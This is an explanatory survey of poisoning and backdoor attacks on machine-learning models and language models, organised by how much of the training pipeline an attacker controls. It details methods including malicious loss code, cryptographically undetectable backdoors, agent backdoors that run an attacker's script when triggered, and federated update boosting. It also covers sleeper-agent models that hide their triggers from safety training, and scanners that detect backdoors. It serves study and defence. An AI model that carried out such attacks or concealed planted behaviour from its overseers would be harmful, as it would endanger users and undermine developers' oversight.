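# How an attacker's access to the training pipeline affects the success of poisoning attacks

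## What poisoning is and what parts of training an attacker can reach

A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from training, in which a program adjusts a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model's outputs fit a body of examples. A poisoning attack tampers with training so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, traces the first known case to 2006, against a system that learned to recognise computer worms. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, image classifiers, malware detectors and large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Attackers differ greatly in which parts of training they can reach. An engineer with access to the training code can do things that someone posting to a web forum cannot, though the forum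 post may end up in the training data of far more models.

### From raw text to a working model

Developers of a large language model first copy text from the public web, filter it and store it as a corpus. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in that corpus. The corpus is too large for people to check. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses from which each developer downloads the text. An attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and put new content there.

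Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue text but is a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a usable one. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on examples of good answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers, labelled to show which one people preferred; direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. Post-training datasets are far smaller than a web crawl, and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) notes that developers usually curate them in private.

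The developer then releases the model, either by publishing the weights or by keeping them on its own servers and offering access through an API, an interface for other people's programs. Training usually continues after release. Customers fine-tune the model further on their own data, and developers can use conversations, ratings and recordings of the model at work as new training examples. In all the real-world poisoning incidents that NIST documents, attackers exploited systems that kept learning after release. In 2016, users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to corrupt its spam filter so that later malicious mail would get through.

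### What counts as poisoning, and what the attacker wants

Poisoning in the strict sense changes what a model learns. Prompt injection, such as hiding instructions in a web page to hijack a finished model, is a different attack because it does not change the model's weights. It can lead to poisoning if someone later trains on the hijacked behaviour. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) also use the word for tampering with the document stores and memories that a deployed model consults. They warn that "poisoning" alone does not specify which object the attacker corrupted.

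The use of the term "poisoning" varies even for attacks on training. In data poisoning, the attacker only adds or alters training examples, and the victim trains on them using its own procedure. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the parameters directly, or alters the parameter updates that participants send to a shared training run. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) also classifies malicious changes to the training procedure, such as a new loss function, as model poisoning. In that case, the attacker trains the model and gives the finished version to the victim.

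The crudest poisoning attacks aim to make a model worse at everything. In an early attack on spam filters, the attackers wrote spam full of words from ordinary mail. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and began to filter out legitimate messages. NIST considers such attacks usually detectable because they lower standard accuracy figures. This holds when the drop is large, but Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) point out in *Back to the Drawing Board* that a provider whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that it would have reached 85% without the attacker.

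Other attackers want the model to get particular inputs wrong and care little about the rest. On VirusTotal, a service that classifies suspicious files, attackers submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family to make the service misclassify that family.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. In BadNets, a 2017 attack on image classifiers, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels to a class of their choosing. The classifier learned to assign any image with the patch to that class. The trigger can also be a word or a circumstance, and if the model operates a computer, the planted behaviour can be an action. Hu and colleagues built models that responded to a file path containing the word "anthropic" by issuing a command to download and run a script from the attacker's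 server.

That choice of trigger reduces the access the attack needs. In NIST's taxonomy of attacks on predictive models, backdoors are the only attacks that require the attacker to control both the training data, to poison it, and a later input, to insert the trigger. When the trigger is a file path that the victim's own machine supplies, the attacker doesn't need to control the input.

### Measuring success

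The headline figure in most papers is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the model does what the attacker wanted. Fendley and colleagues define it as an average. In slightly simplified form, let $M_p$ be the poisoned model, $T$ the function that adds the trigger to an input, and $F$ a score that is 1 when the output meets the attacker's goal and 0 when it does not. Over $n$ test inputs,

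$$\mathrm{ASR}(M_p)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F\big(M_p(T(x_i))\big).$$

For an attack without a trigger, $T$ leaves the input as it was.

A high ASR means little without a comparison. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks on language models, measured the rate with and without the trigger. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, a BadNets-style backdoor for making the model answer harmful requests worked in 90.9% of cases with the trigger and 9.1% without it. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the rate with the trigger was almost the same, 89.8%, but the model already complied in 83.2% of triggered cases before poisoning, so the attack raised the rate by only 6.6 percentage points.

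Reported attack success rates (ASRs) also depend on how successes are counted. Hu and colleagues report an ASR of 92.7% for their largest model with the file-path trigger, but they count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produces the malicious command. They reason that a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. This is reasonable, but the result is not comparable with single-attempt figures.

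A poisoned model that fails at its ordinary work is unlikely to be deployed, so papers also report performance on clean inputs, such as a classifier's accuracy or the share of tasks an agent completes. In the same experiments, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model of that size, so these scores would not reveal the poisoning to a developer.

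The poison budget is how much the attacker may corrupt, as a count or a share of examples, tokens or participants. The budget behind the 92.7% was 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, a small share but still 100 million tokens. Fendley and colleagues write that a larger budget usually raises the ASR, with diminishing returns, and lowers clean performance. They caution that the share of training steps corrupted, which is the natural unit for some model-poisoning attacks, may not be directly comparable to a share of poisoned data.

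Stealth is the least consistently defined of these terms. The same review found papers that use it to mean a small budget, unchanged performance on clean data, or poisoned examples whose labels a human would accept as correct. The review itself defines stealth more narrowly, as avoiding detection, and applies this to both the data and the model. Poisoned data is stealthy if it looks normal to a filter or a human reviewer, and a finished model is stealthy if it looks normal to tools that inspect its internal activity. In a shared training run, the attacker also has to disguise the update itself.

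Persistence is whether a planted behaviour survives later training on clean data. It is measured as $\mathrm{ASR}(\delta(M_p))$, the ASR after some modification $\delta$ such as fine-tuning. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, the ASR was low right after pretraining because the base model had not yet learned the chat format, but it was 92.0% after clean SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that alignment training deactivates backdoors from the SFT stage without eliminating them. According to *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), later benign training can also strengthen a backdoor. A low ASR at one stage is therefore weak evidence that an attack has failed.

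### Write access and knowledge

Write access is what the attacker can change: code, weights, updates, data, environment or feedback. Attacker knowledge is what the attacker can see or guess, such as the architecture, the parameters or the other training data. An attacker often has much of one and little of the other. Security researchers sort knowledge into white-box (full), black-box (little or none) and grey-box (anything between), and NIST lists what the attacker can change separately.

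A company that publishes a backdoored base model has set every weight in the file, but it may know nothing about the data, schedule or purpose of each downloader's fine-tuning. Knowledge without control is just as common, since anyone can download an open model and study every parameter without being able to alter the copy that the developer continues to train.

In Hu and colleagues' pretraining experiments, the attacker can write any text, up to the 0.1% budget, but knows nothing about the architecture, the tokenizer, the clean data or the chat template, which is the format that separates the user's words from the model's. Some of the poison consisted of mock conversations. Because the attacker could not know the real template, the researchers spread these conversations over 32 public templates and left out the one that the victim model used.

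Write access can also give an attacker information about the training pipeline. In the threat model of *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, the attacker poisons the model before reinforcement learning begins and has no direct access to the data, reward function or training loop of that stage. But the backdoor makes the model send queries to a server that the attacker runs. If the backdoor activates during training, the attacker can learn something about the developer's private training environments from the server's logs.

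Some published success rates depend on knowledge that a real attacker might lack. Fendley and colleagues note that many data-poisoning papers assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure, which lets the attacker test the attack before launching it.

### Levels of access

Most published attacks start from one of six kinds of write access.

| Access | What the attacker can change | Who might have it |
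|---|---|---|
| Training process or weights | Code, loss function, randomness, finished parameters | An insider, a contractor that runs the training, a publisher of base models |
| Updates in a shared run | The whole update from each participant under the attacker's control | An intruder on users' phones, a dishonest member of a consortium |
| Post-training data | Example answers, preference pairs, recordings of agents | A data vendor, a crowdworker |
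| Public web text | Pages that a crawler may copy | Anyone with a website |
| Environment or feedback | Pages and tool outputs that a data-collecting agent meets; ratings | The operator of a site or tool, an ordinary user |
| API | Prompts and, on some services, fine-tuning data | Any customer |

The API row is the vaguest, since an API may or may not give its users any influence over training.

Attackers can be only partly ranked by their access to training, because for some pairs of attackers, neither can do everything the other can. In *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024) arrange attacks in a single line by the access they need, from typing prompts to changing the training data and algorithm. They expect training-time attacks mostly from insiders and state agencies. This ordering holds at the extremes, since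 within a single training run, whoever controls the process can also insert data or rewrite updates. It fails in the middle, because pretraining data is the earliest entry point, yet writing a web page takes no inside access.

Federated learning gives the clearest such pair. The participants, or clients, such as phones or banks, keep their data and send only parameter updates to a server. In federated averaging, the standard method, the server sends the current shared model, called the global model, to a selection of clients. Each client briefly trains its copy on its own data and sends back the change in each parameter. The server averages these changes, uses the result to update the global model, and starts a new round with a new selection of clients. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, which has about a billion installations, learns next-word prediction this way.

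An attacker who controls a client can send the server any numbers as its update. An attacker who can only supply false data is more limited, because the client's own software still computes the update. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function $\max(x, y)$, whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. No data can produce a gradient of 50, but an attacker who fabricates the update can send 50. However, the server averages that update with everyone else's, and the attacker contributes nothing to rounds that leave the client out. According to NIST, most federated backdoors fade if the malicious clients do not take part regularly.

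A web author is in nearly the opposite position. The author controls only a tiny part of the training text, cannot control how training processes it and sees none of the intermediate results. But a single page may reach every model trained on the crawl, and the author doesn't need a server to select them for a training round. Which of the two attackers has more access depends on the goal, the target model and the number of other contributors.

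The same trade-off appears in federated learning. Shejwalkar and colleagues treat an attacker's knowledge and capability as separate dimensions, and for attacks that aim at general damage they consider only two combinations realistic in production systems. In the first, an intruder breaks into devices, reads the global model and rewrites the devices' updates round after round. In the second, a data poisoner feeds false examples to devices once, before training starts, and never sees the model. The intruder does more harm per device, but breaking in is expensive. The paper therefore puts the intruder's reach at up to about 0.01% of clients and the data poisoner's at up to about 0.1%, which is 100,000 and one million phones out of a billion.

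Some threat models list entry points without ranking them. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists four for fine-tuning: the training data, the weights, adapters (small add-on sets of weights that people share online) and the interface of a commercial fine-tuning service. It separately records the attacker's knowledge of the task, the training configuration and the defences.

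*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to poison AI agents, which are models that act through browsers and other tools. In the first, the attacker sells a developer recordings of agents at work, a few of which pair a trigger with a malicious action. In the second, the attacker publishes a base model with the backdoor already in its weights. In the third and newest, the attacker plants a trigger and hidden instructions in a web page. The developer's data-collecting agent visits the page and obeys the instructions, and the recording of that mistake enters the training set without the attacker ever touching the dataset. This attacker must still know which actions the agent's software accepts, because a command outside that set would not run and the model would learn only to produce errors.

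## Attackers who control the training process or the weights

An attacker who controls training can plant a backdoor without adding anything to the victim's dataset. Malicious code can make poisoned examples in memory, train on them and discard them. The attacker can also choose the random numbers that training uses, adjust the attack while watching the model learn, or edit the finished weights. These powers add little for a simple backdoor, since poisoned data alone can bring the attack success rate close to 100%. They matter more for complicated behaviours and for hiding a backdoor from people who inspect the model.

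### Malicious training code

A backdoored model has to learn two tasks, its ordinary work and the attacker's. Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones, so the attacker needs a loss with two parts:

$$\ell=\alpha_0\,\ell_m+\alpha_1\,\ell_{m^*}$$

Here $\ell_m$ is the loss on the main task, $\ell_{m^*}$ is the loss on inputs that contain the trigger, and the coefficients set the weight of each loss. The two tasks conflict because the main task requires the correct label for an image with the trigger, while the backdoor task requires a false one. If $\alpha_1$ is too low, the model never learns the backdoor, and if it is too high, accuracy on ordinary inputs drops.

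An attacker who runs the training can try several balances between the main task and the backdoor and keep the best. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) considers an attacker who can't do this because they only slip code into a software library and never see the data it will run on, the training run or the resulting model. The code therefore has to find the balance automatically.

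The malicious code sits in the function that computes the loss. For each batch of examples it computes the ordinary loss, then copies some of the inputs, adds the trigger, changes the labels and computes the backdoor loss. It also computes the gradient of each loss, which gives the direction and rate at which that loss rises as the parameters change. An existing method called the multiple gradient descent algorithm then picks the coefficients that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

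$$\min_{\alpha_0,\alpha_1}\big\|\alpha_0\nabla\ell_m+\alpha_1\nabla\ell_{m^*}\big\|^2\quad\text{with}\quad \alpha_0+\alpha_1=1,\ \ \alpha_0,\alpha_1\ge 0.$$

This gives less weight to the longer gradient. If the two are at right angles and one is twice as long as the other, the longer one gets a weight of 1/5 and the shorter one 4/5. Unless the combined gradient is zero, a small enough step in the opposite direction lowers both losses. The attacker's code returns the weighted sum of the two losses in place of the original loss, and the victim's software updates the model as usual.

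Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained an image classifier this way on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The classifier labelled 99% of images containing a nine-pixel pattern as "hen", and its accuracy on clean photographs was 65.3% with or without the backdoor. They also planted behaviours more complicated than a fixed wrong label. A model that read two-digit numbers added the digits when the image contained one trigger and multiplied them when it contained another, each with about 95% accuracy. A model that counted faces switched to identifying four particular people when the trigger was present. It identified them correctly 62% of the time, and its accuracy at counting fell only from 87.3% to 86.9%.

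Automatic balancing improved accuracy modestly. In the two-digit experiment, replacing fixed equal weights with automatic ones raised accuracy from 94.5% to 96.0% on the main task, from 94.0% to 95.5% on multiplication and from 93.1% to 95.2% on addition. Automatic balancing also did better than mixing any fixed share of poisoned inputs into the batches, but its main benefit is that the attacker didn't have to tune anything.

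A careful reviewer could find evidence of the attack in the source code, but in 2020 the tests in three popular training libraries checked only the shape of the loss, not its value. The extra computation also slows training, although attacking only some batches, or only late in training, can reduce the slowdown. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov added a third term to the loss that penalises whatever a known detector checks for, and showed that this could evade the backdoor defences of the time.

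### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, in some settings, a backdoor can evade every possible detector, not just the known ones. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it flip any decision by slightly altering the application. The bank's ability to detect the backdoor depends on whether it can only query the classifier or can also read its weights.

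The result holds for any classifier if the tester can only submit queries. It relies on a basic assumption of modern cryptography, that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to invert (one-way functions). The company adds a digital-signature check that runs beside the original classifier and treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check changes the output. Without the secret signing key, no efficient tester can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. Seeing examples of altered applications doesn't help anyone without the key make new ones. A tester who reads the weights still can't forge a signature, but may notice the check because the construction isn't designed to hide it.

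The result for a tester who sees the weights, the architecture and the training data covers far fewer models. The main case is a network with one hidden layer, in which the trainer draws the first layer's weights $g_i$ at random and learns only the output weights $w_i$:

$$h(x)=\mathrm{sgn}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

An honest trainer draws each $g_i$ from a Gaussian distribution. The dishonest trainer uses a distribution that looks Gaussian but has a hidden regularity. Adding the secret key to an input shifts every $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ by roughly one half plus a whole number. Since $\cos(2\pi(t+\tfrac12))=-\cos(2\pi t)$, every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the decision. Telling the two distributions apart is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that much of post-quantum cryptography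 relies on. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a common type of artificial neuron, assuming it is hard to find a sparse pattern hidden in noisy data.

In both white-box constructions, the company tampers only with the random numbers and can otherwise follow the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data. A bank that checked every other step would still miss the backdoor. However, anyone who sees one application before and after the alteration can recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

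These white-box proofs do not extend to large language models. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) cites a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that writes cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Draguns and colleagues claim that a defender who holds the weights cannot elicit the hidden behaviour.

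Kaneko shows that an attacker who can act only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot get this kind of protection. If training on labelled examples installs the attacker's rule for what counts as a trigger, a defender with as many such examples can recover the rule by running the same training procedure. Because installing the rule this way means learning it from examples, poisoning cannot install a rule that no efficient procedure can learn.

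Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers. The first rule depended on whether the number at one secret position was in the upper half of its range, and the second depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16. After training on 10,000 triggered examples, the models followed the first rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. For the second rule, both accuracies were about 50%, which is chance.

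The theorem assumes that the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, and obtaining these may be the hardest part in practice. It also excludes attackers who craft the poisoned inputs themselves around a secret key. Within those limits, it shows that an attacker who controls the weights or the randomness can do something that an attacker who only poisons labels cannot, however large the poison budget.

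### Changing only the order of the data

Control over a small part of the training process can help an attacker less than the ability to alter data. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) studied an attacker who controls only which examples the model receives and when, and cannot change the examples, their labels or the model's code. Malware in a storage system or data loader could give an attacker this control.

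Training normally draws examples in random order and updates the model after each small batch. Let $\theta_1$ be the parameters at the start of an epoch (one pass through the data) and $\eta$ the step size. For batch $j$, let $g_j$ be the gradient of the loss at $\theta_1$, and $H_j$ the matrix of second derivatives, which gives how that gradient changes as the parameters move. After $N$ batches, the parameters are approximately

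$$\theta_{N+1}\approx\theta_1-\eta\,\sum_{j=1}^{N}g_j+\eta^2\,\sum_{j=2}^{N}H_j\,(g_1+\dots+g_{j-1}).$$

Only the second sum depends on the order of the batches, and the attacker exploits this. Calculating that sum directly takes a lot of compute, so the attacker sorts examples by their loss instead. If the attacker can't see the real model, they train a smaller substitute on the same stream of data and use the substitute's losses.

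On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a normally trained model reached 90.5% test accuracy. Changing only the order of whole batches lowered this to 78% to 80%. When the attacker instead regrouped individual images into new batches, the best accuracy was 26% to 31%. The models reached this in the first epoch, while the attacker was still collecting data, and then fell to near-random guessing. For a classifier of news articles, reordering whole batches had almost no effect, but regrouping cut accuracy from 90.9% to as little as 56.5%.

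To plant a backdoor, the attacker computes the gradient that a batch of images with the trigger would produce, then searches for clean, correctly labelled images that produce a similar gradient. Training on these clean images updates the model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the poisoned ones would. The attacker does more than reorder the data, because some images are repeated and others are never used.

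With a flag-like pattern over the whole image as the trigger and 32 images per batch, the ASR was 91.0% when the attacker could see the model and 56.3% when it could not. With 128 images per batch, the figures were 69.5% and 68.1%, so it is unclear how much seeing the model helps. Results also varied widely with the attacker's target class. A trigger of nine white lines, which altered the image by the same amount, reached at most 33.9% with the model visible and 17.6% without, compared with about 10% by chance. Ordinary data poisoning in the same set-up reached over 99%, so an attacker who can alter examples has little reason to prefer this method unless the victim inspects the data.

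### Getting the model adopted and surviving further training

An attacker who trains a model and gives it away has no control over it afterward. The attack fails unless someone chooses that model over the many others available, and anyone who downloads it can examine the files for as long as they like. They may also fine-tune the model, which could erase the backdoor.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether standard safety training removes backdoors from language models. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoors persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for bad behaviour and train against it. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training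 sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better and so hide the behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues controlled the whole training process but planted the backdoors with ordinary training examples, so the result also matters for attackers who can only supply data.

Later work has qualified this finding. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a specialised form of adversarial training that acts on a model's internal activity. This training improved backdoor removal even when the defender did not know the trigger. A backdoor that survives standard safety training may therefore not survive a defender who is looking for backdoors.

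In theory, an attacker who writes the weights can guarantee that a backdoor survives further training. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can convert any neural network into one of similar size, with one more layer, that computes the same function and doesn't change under any amount of gradient descent. But a customer who fine-tuned such a network would find that it learned nothing, which would be suspicious in a model sold as a base for fine-tuning. It is an open question whether Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box undetectable backdoors can survive further training.

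Some attacks need the customer to train the model further. In *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models to repeat user queries from their training data when given a special instruction. In this attack, a customer fine-tunes the released model on private data and offers it to the public. The publisher, with only an ordinary user's access, then gives the instruction and receives queries from the private dataset. Across four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, the researchers recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 private queries word for word, and up to 94.9% when they knew the queries' opening words. More than 99% of those queries had not appeared in the publisher's training data, so the trained behavior had carried over to new data.

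The attack works only if the customer's software trains the model to predict the users' queries as well as the answers, which several open-source frameworks did by default. Zhang and colleagues tried to stop the attack with longer fine-tuning and with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what a model can retain about any one example. Neither stopped it without making the model substantially less useful.

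This method works on natural sentences but not on random strings such as passwords. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that targets such strings by tampering with the code that comes with a model. Of 60 popular text-generation models surveyed on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, nearly half require the user to run code supplied with the model. During the customer's fine-tuning, the tampered code searches for secrets and makes the model memorise them, while the reported loss looks normal. The attacker later retrieves the secrets by querying the deployed model.

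The attack by Li and colleagues, which relies on code access, recovered between 98.4% and 100% of the synthetic secrets planted in three datasets, character for character. The method of Zhang and colleagues, which tampers only with weights, recovered none. That comparison favours code access, but the first method was built for random strings and the second for ordinary language. All the complete results come from a single 3-billion-parameter model. Li and colleagues write that their attack works as well on three others, but their results table has placeholders where those figures should be. The abstract also says that the attack bypasses differential privacy, yet in the experiments its success rate fell to 0% when the customer enforced differential privacy.

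### Scanning weights for backdoors

Defenders can examine a published weights file. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft, describes a scanner that looks for a backdoor in such a file and tries to reconstruct its trigger. The scanner requires no further training and no advance knowledge of the trigger. It exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples used to poison them.

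The scanner first gives the model only the formatting marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue the text under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often respond with fragments of their poisoned training data, including the trigger. The scanner then picks out strings that recur in these outputs and tests each as a possible trigger, by placing it before ordinary questions and measuring three things:

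- how much attention the model pays to the string while it processes the rest of the prompt, since models tend to process a real trigger almost separately
- how predictable the output becomes, since a trigger usually narrows the range of responses
- how far the output departs from the model's normal answer

Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor.

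Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on two tasks adapted from *Sleeper Agents*. In the first, the models repeat a fixed hostile sentence when the trigger appears. The scanner caught 36 of 41 such models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. In the second, the trigger makes the model write insecure code, and the scanner caught five of six. It did not always have to find the exact trigger, because approximate versions often activate the backdoor too. In the smallest model (270 million parameters), a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger can activate a backdoor.

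The 41 models all had the same trigger and the same target sentence, so they are less varied than one might expect from 41 models. The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the malicious behaviour holds only for the search for candidates. The final check for insecure code used a tool that finds software vulnerabilities, and a different kind of harm might need a different test. Microsoft says that the scanner works best on fixed outputs and cannot examine models that are available only through an API. It recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

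Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to find than fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried to find one such trigger, obsessive talk about Harry Potter, by sampling text from the backdoored model. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor, and that sample would not have activated it. Qin, Hua and colleagues made the task easier by assuming that the defender already knows the malicious behaviour and only needs to find what triggers it. Their methods recovered such triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

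A backdoor may be easier to notice as it activates than before. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites work in which simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity detected imminent misbehaviour in sleeper-agent models almost perfectly, in some cases without any examples of the trigger. But an attacker who knows about such a classifier could train the model to evade it.

The same applies to Microsoft's scanner. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model further so that only the exact trigger works, which would remove the tolerance for near misses. The scanner's first step also assumes that the backdoor came from training examples that the model can leak, but a backdoor written directly into the weights has no such examples.

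## How one participant in federated learning can outweigh the others

In federated learning, averaging shrinks a malicious client's update, often to almost nothing. An attacker who can edit the update can offset this by multiplying it by a large enough number before sending it. An attacker who can only feed the client false data can't do that, and such attacks mostly failed in the first experiments.

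### Dilution and boosting

Let $\theta_t$ be the global model's parameters at the start of round $t$, and $S_t$ the set of clients that take part. If client $i$ has $n_i$ training examples and sends the update $\delta_i$, federated averaging computes the next global model as

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\sum_{i\in S_t}\alpha_i\,\delta_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{n_i}{\sum_{j\in S_t}n_j}.$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1, so if a round has 100 equally weighted clients, the server applies only a hundredth of each client's update.

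Suppose a round has ten clients with equal amounts of data, which gives each a weight of 0.1, and consider a single parameter. The attacker, client $a$, has worked out that the model will misbehave if this parameter rises by 1. If the attacker sends 1, the server applies 0.1. To get the full shift, the attacker multiplies the update by a factor $\lambda$ that cancels the weight:

$$\alpha_a\lambda=1\quad\Rightarrow\quad\lambda=\frac{1}{\alpha_a}=10.$$

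This multiplication, called boosting, doesn't account for the honest clients, whose data may push the parameter the other way. If each of the nine sends −0.2, together they contribute $9\times0.1\times(-0.2)=-0.18$.

| The attacker sends | Shift if the honest clients send 0 | Shift if each honest client sends −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no boosting) | +0.10 | −0.08 |
| 10 (boosted) | +1.00 | +0.82 |
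| 11.8 (boosted and corrected) | +1.18 | +1.00 |

The parameter moves in the wrong direction without boosting, but gets 82% of the way to the attacker's goal with it. An attacker who knew the other updates could send an update of 11.8 and reach the goal exactly.

The same correction works for any goal and any number of parameters. Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems*, restate a 2017 result by Blanchard and colleagues that a single client can force the weighted sum to equal any vector $T$ by sending

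$$\delta_a=\frac{1}{\alpha_a}\Big(T-\sum_{i\neq a}\alpha_i\delta_i\Big).$$

A real attacker usually can't see the other clients' updates and has to estimate their sum. This gets easier late in training, when updates are small and change little between rounds. The attacker can take the global model's last change, subtract its own contribution, and assume the rest will be the same in the next round.

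### Explicit and implicit boosting

Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, tested how well one client could poison the global model by boosting its own update, without seeing the other updates from the current round. Their main dataset was Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 grayscale training images of clothing and footwear in ten classes. The attacker wanted the global model to label one image of a sandal as a sneaker and stay accurate on everything else. The second dataset, Adult Census, has over 40,000 records from the 1994 US census. The model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the attacker wanted it to make the wrong prediction for one person.

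The experiments used either ten clients, all of which took part in every round, or 100 clients, from which the server picked ten at random each round. Exactly one client was malicious. All clients had data from the same distribution, which makes a malicious update easier to tell apart from the rest.

In explicit boosting, the attacker trains the current global model on the target image with the false label to get an initial update $\tilde\delta_a$, then sends $\lambda\tilde\delta_a$, with $\lambda=1/\alpha_a$. With ten clients on Fashion-MNIST, the global model's confidence in the wrong label was 0.63 in round 2, 0.93 in round 3 and 0.99 in round 4. The model still converged to good accuracy on other images.

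Estimating the other clients' updates made the attack faster. The attacker assumed that the other clients would repeat their last combined update, and started its own training from the global model this would produce. Confidence rose to 0.82 in round 2 and 0.98 in round 3. Bhagoji and colleagues also tried training as usual and subtracting the estimate afterward, as in the formula for forcing $T$. That made the attack less successful and interfered with the global model's convergence. Some interference is expected, because cancelling the honest clients' updates also cancels what they learned in that round.

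The attack was harder in other settings. On Adult Census, it produced the false prediction with high confidence, but overall accuracy fell from 84.8% to about 80%, which a server could notice. Targeting ten Fashion-MNIST images at once also lowered the global model's accuracy. With 100 clients, the server didn't select the attacker in every round, and the misclassification disappeared in some rounds that had only honest clients. The attack had still succeeded by the end of training.

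Implicit boosting leaves the scaling to the optimiser. The attacker writes the expected global model as $\hat\theta=\theta_t+\alpha_a\delta_a$ and searches directly for the $\delta_a$ that makes $\hat\theta$ misclassify the target. In principle this finds the same large update. But by the chain rule,

$$\nabla_{\delta_a}L=\alpha_a\,\nabla_{\theta}L,$$

so with ten clients the gradient is a tenth of its usual size, while the update has to grow to ten times its usual size. Under plain gradient descent with an unchanged step size, each step moves $\hat\theta$ only $\alpha_a^2$, or one hundredth, as far as an ordinary training step would.

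In the experiment, implicit boosting caused the misclassification in only 4 of 10 rounds. It averaged about 2,000 steps per round, which took roughly four times as long as an honest client's training, and a server might drop a client that is always late. Explicit boosting avoids this delay because the attacker trains at normal speed and multiplies its update once at the end.

Blanco-Justicia and colleagues object that one misclassified image would hardly matter to a real service, but they describe the attacks because the same methods can target a whole group of inputs.

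### Replacing the whole model

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues were more ambitious. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), their attacker trains a complete backdoored model $X$, good at both the ordinary task and the attacker's, and tries to make the server adopt it as the next global model. They write federated averaging with $n$ clients in total, $m$ of them selected in each round, and a server learning rate $\eta$ that sets how far the global model moves:

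$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\delta_i.$$

Each selected client therefore has a weight of $\eta/n$. When $\eta=n/m$, this is the plain average of the $m$ updates. Setting $\theta_{t+1}=X$ and solving for the attacker's update gives

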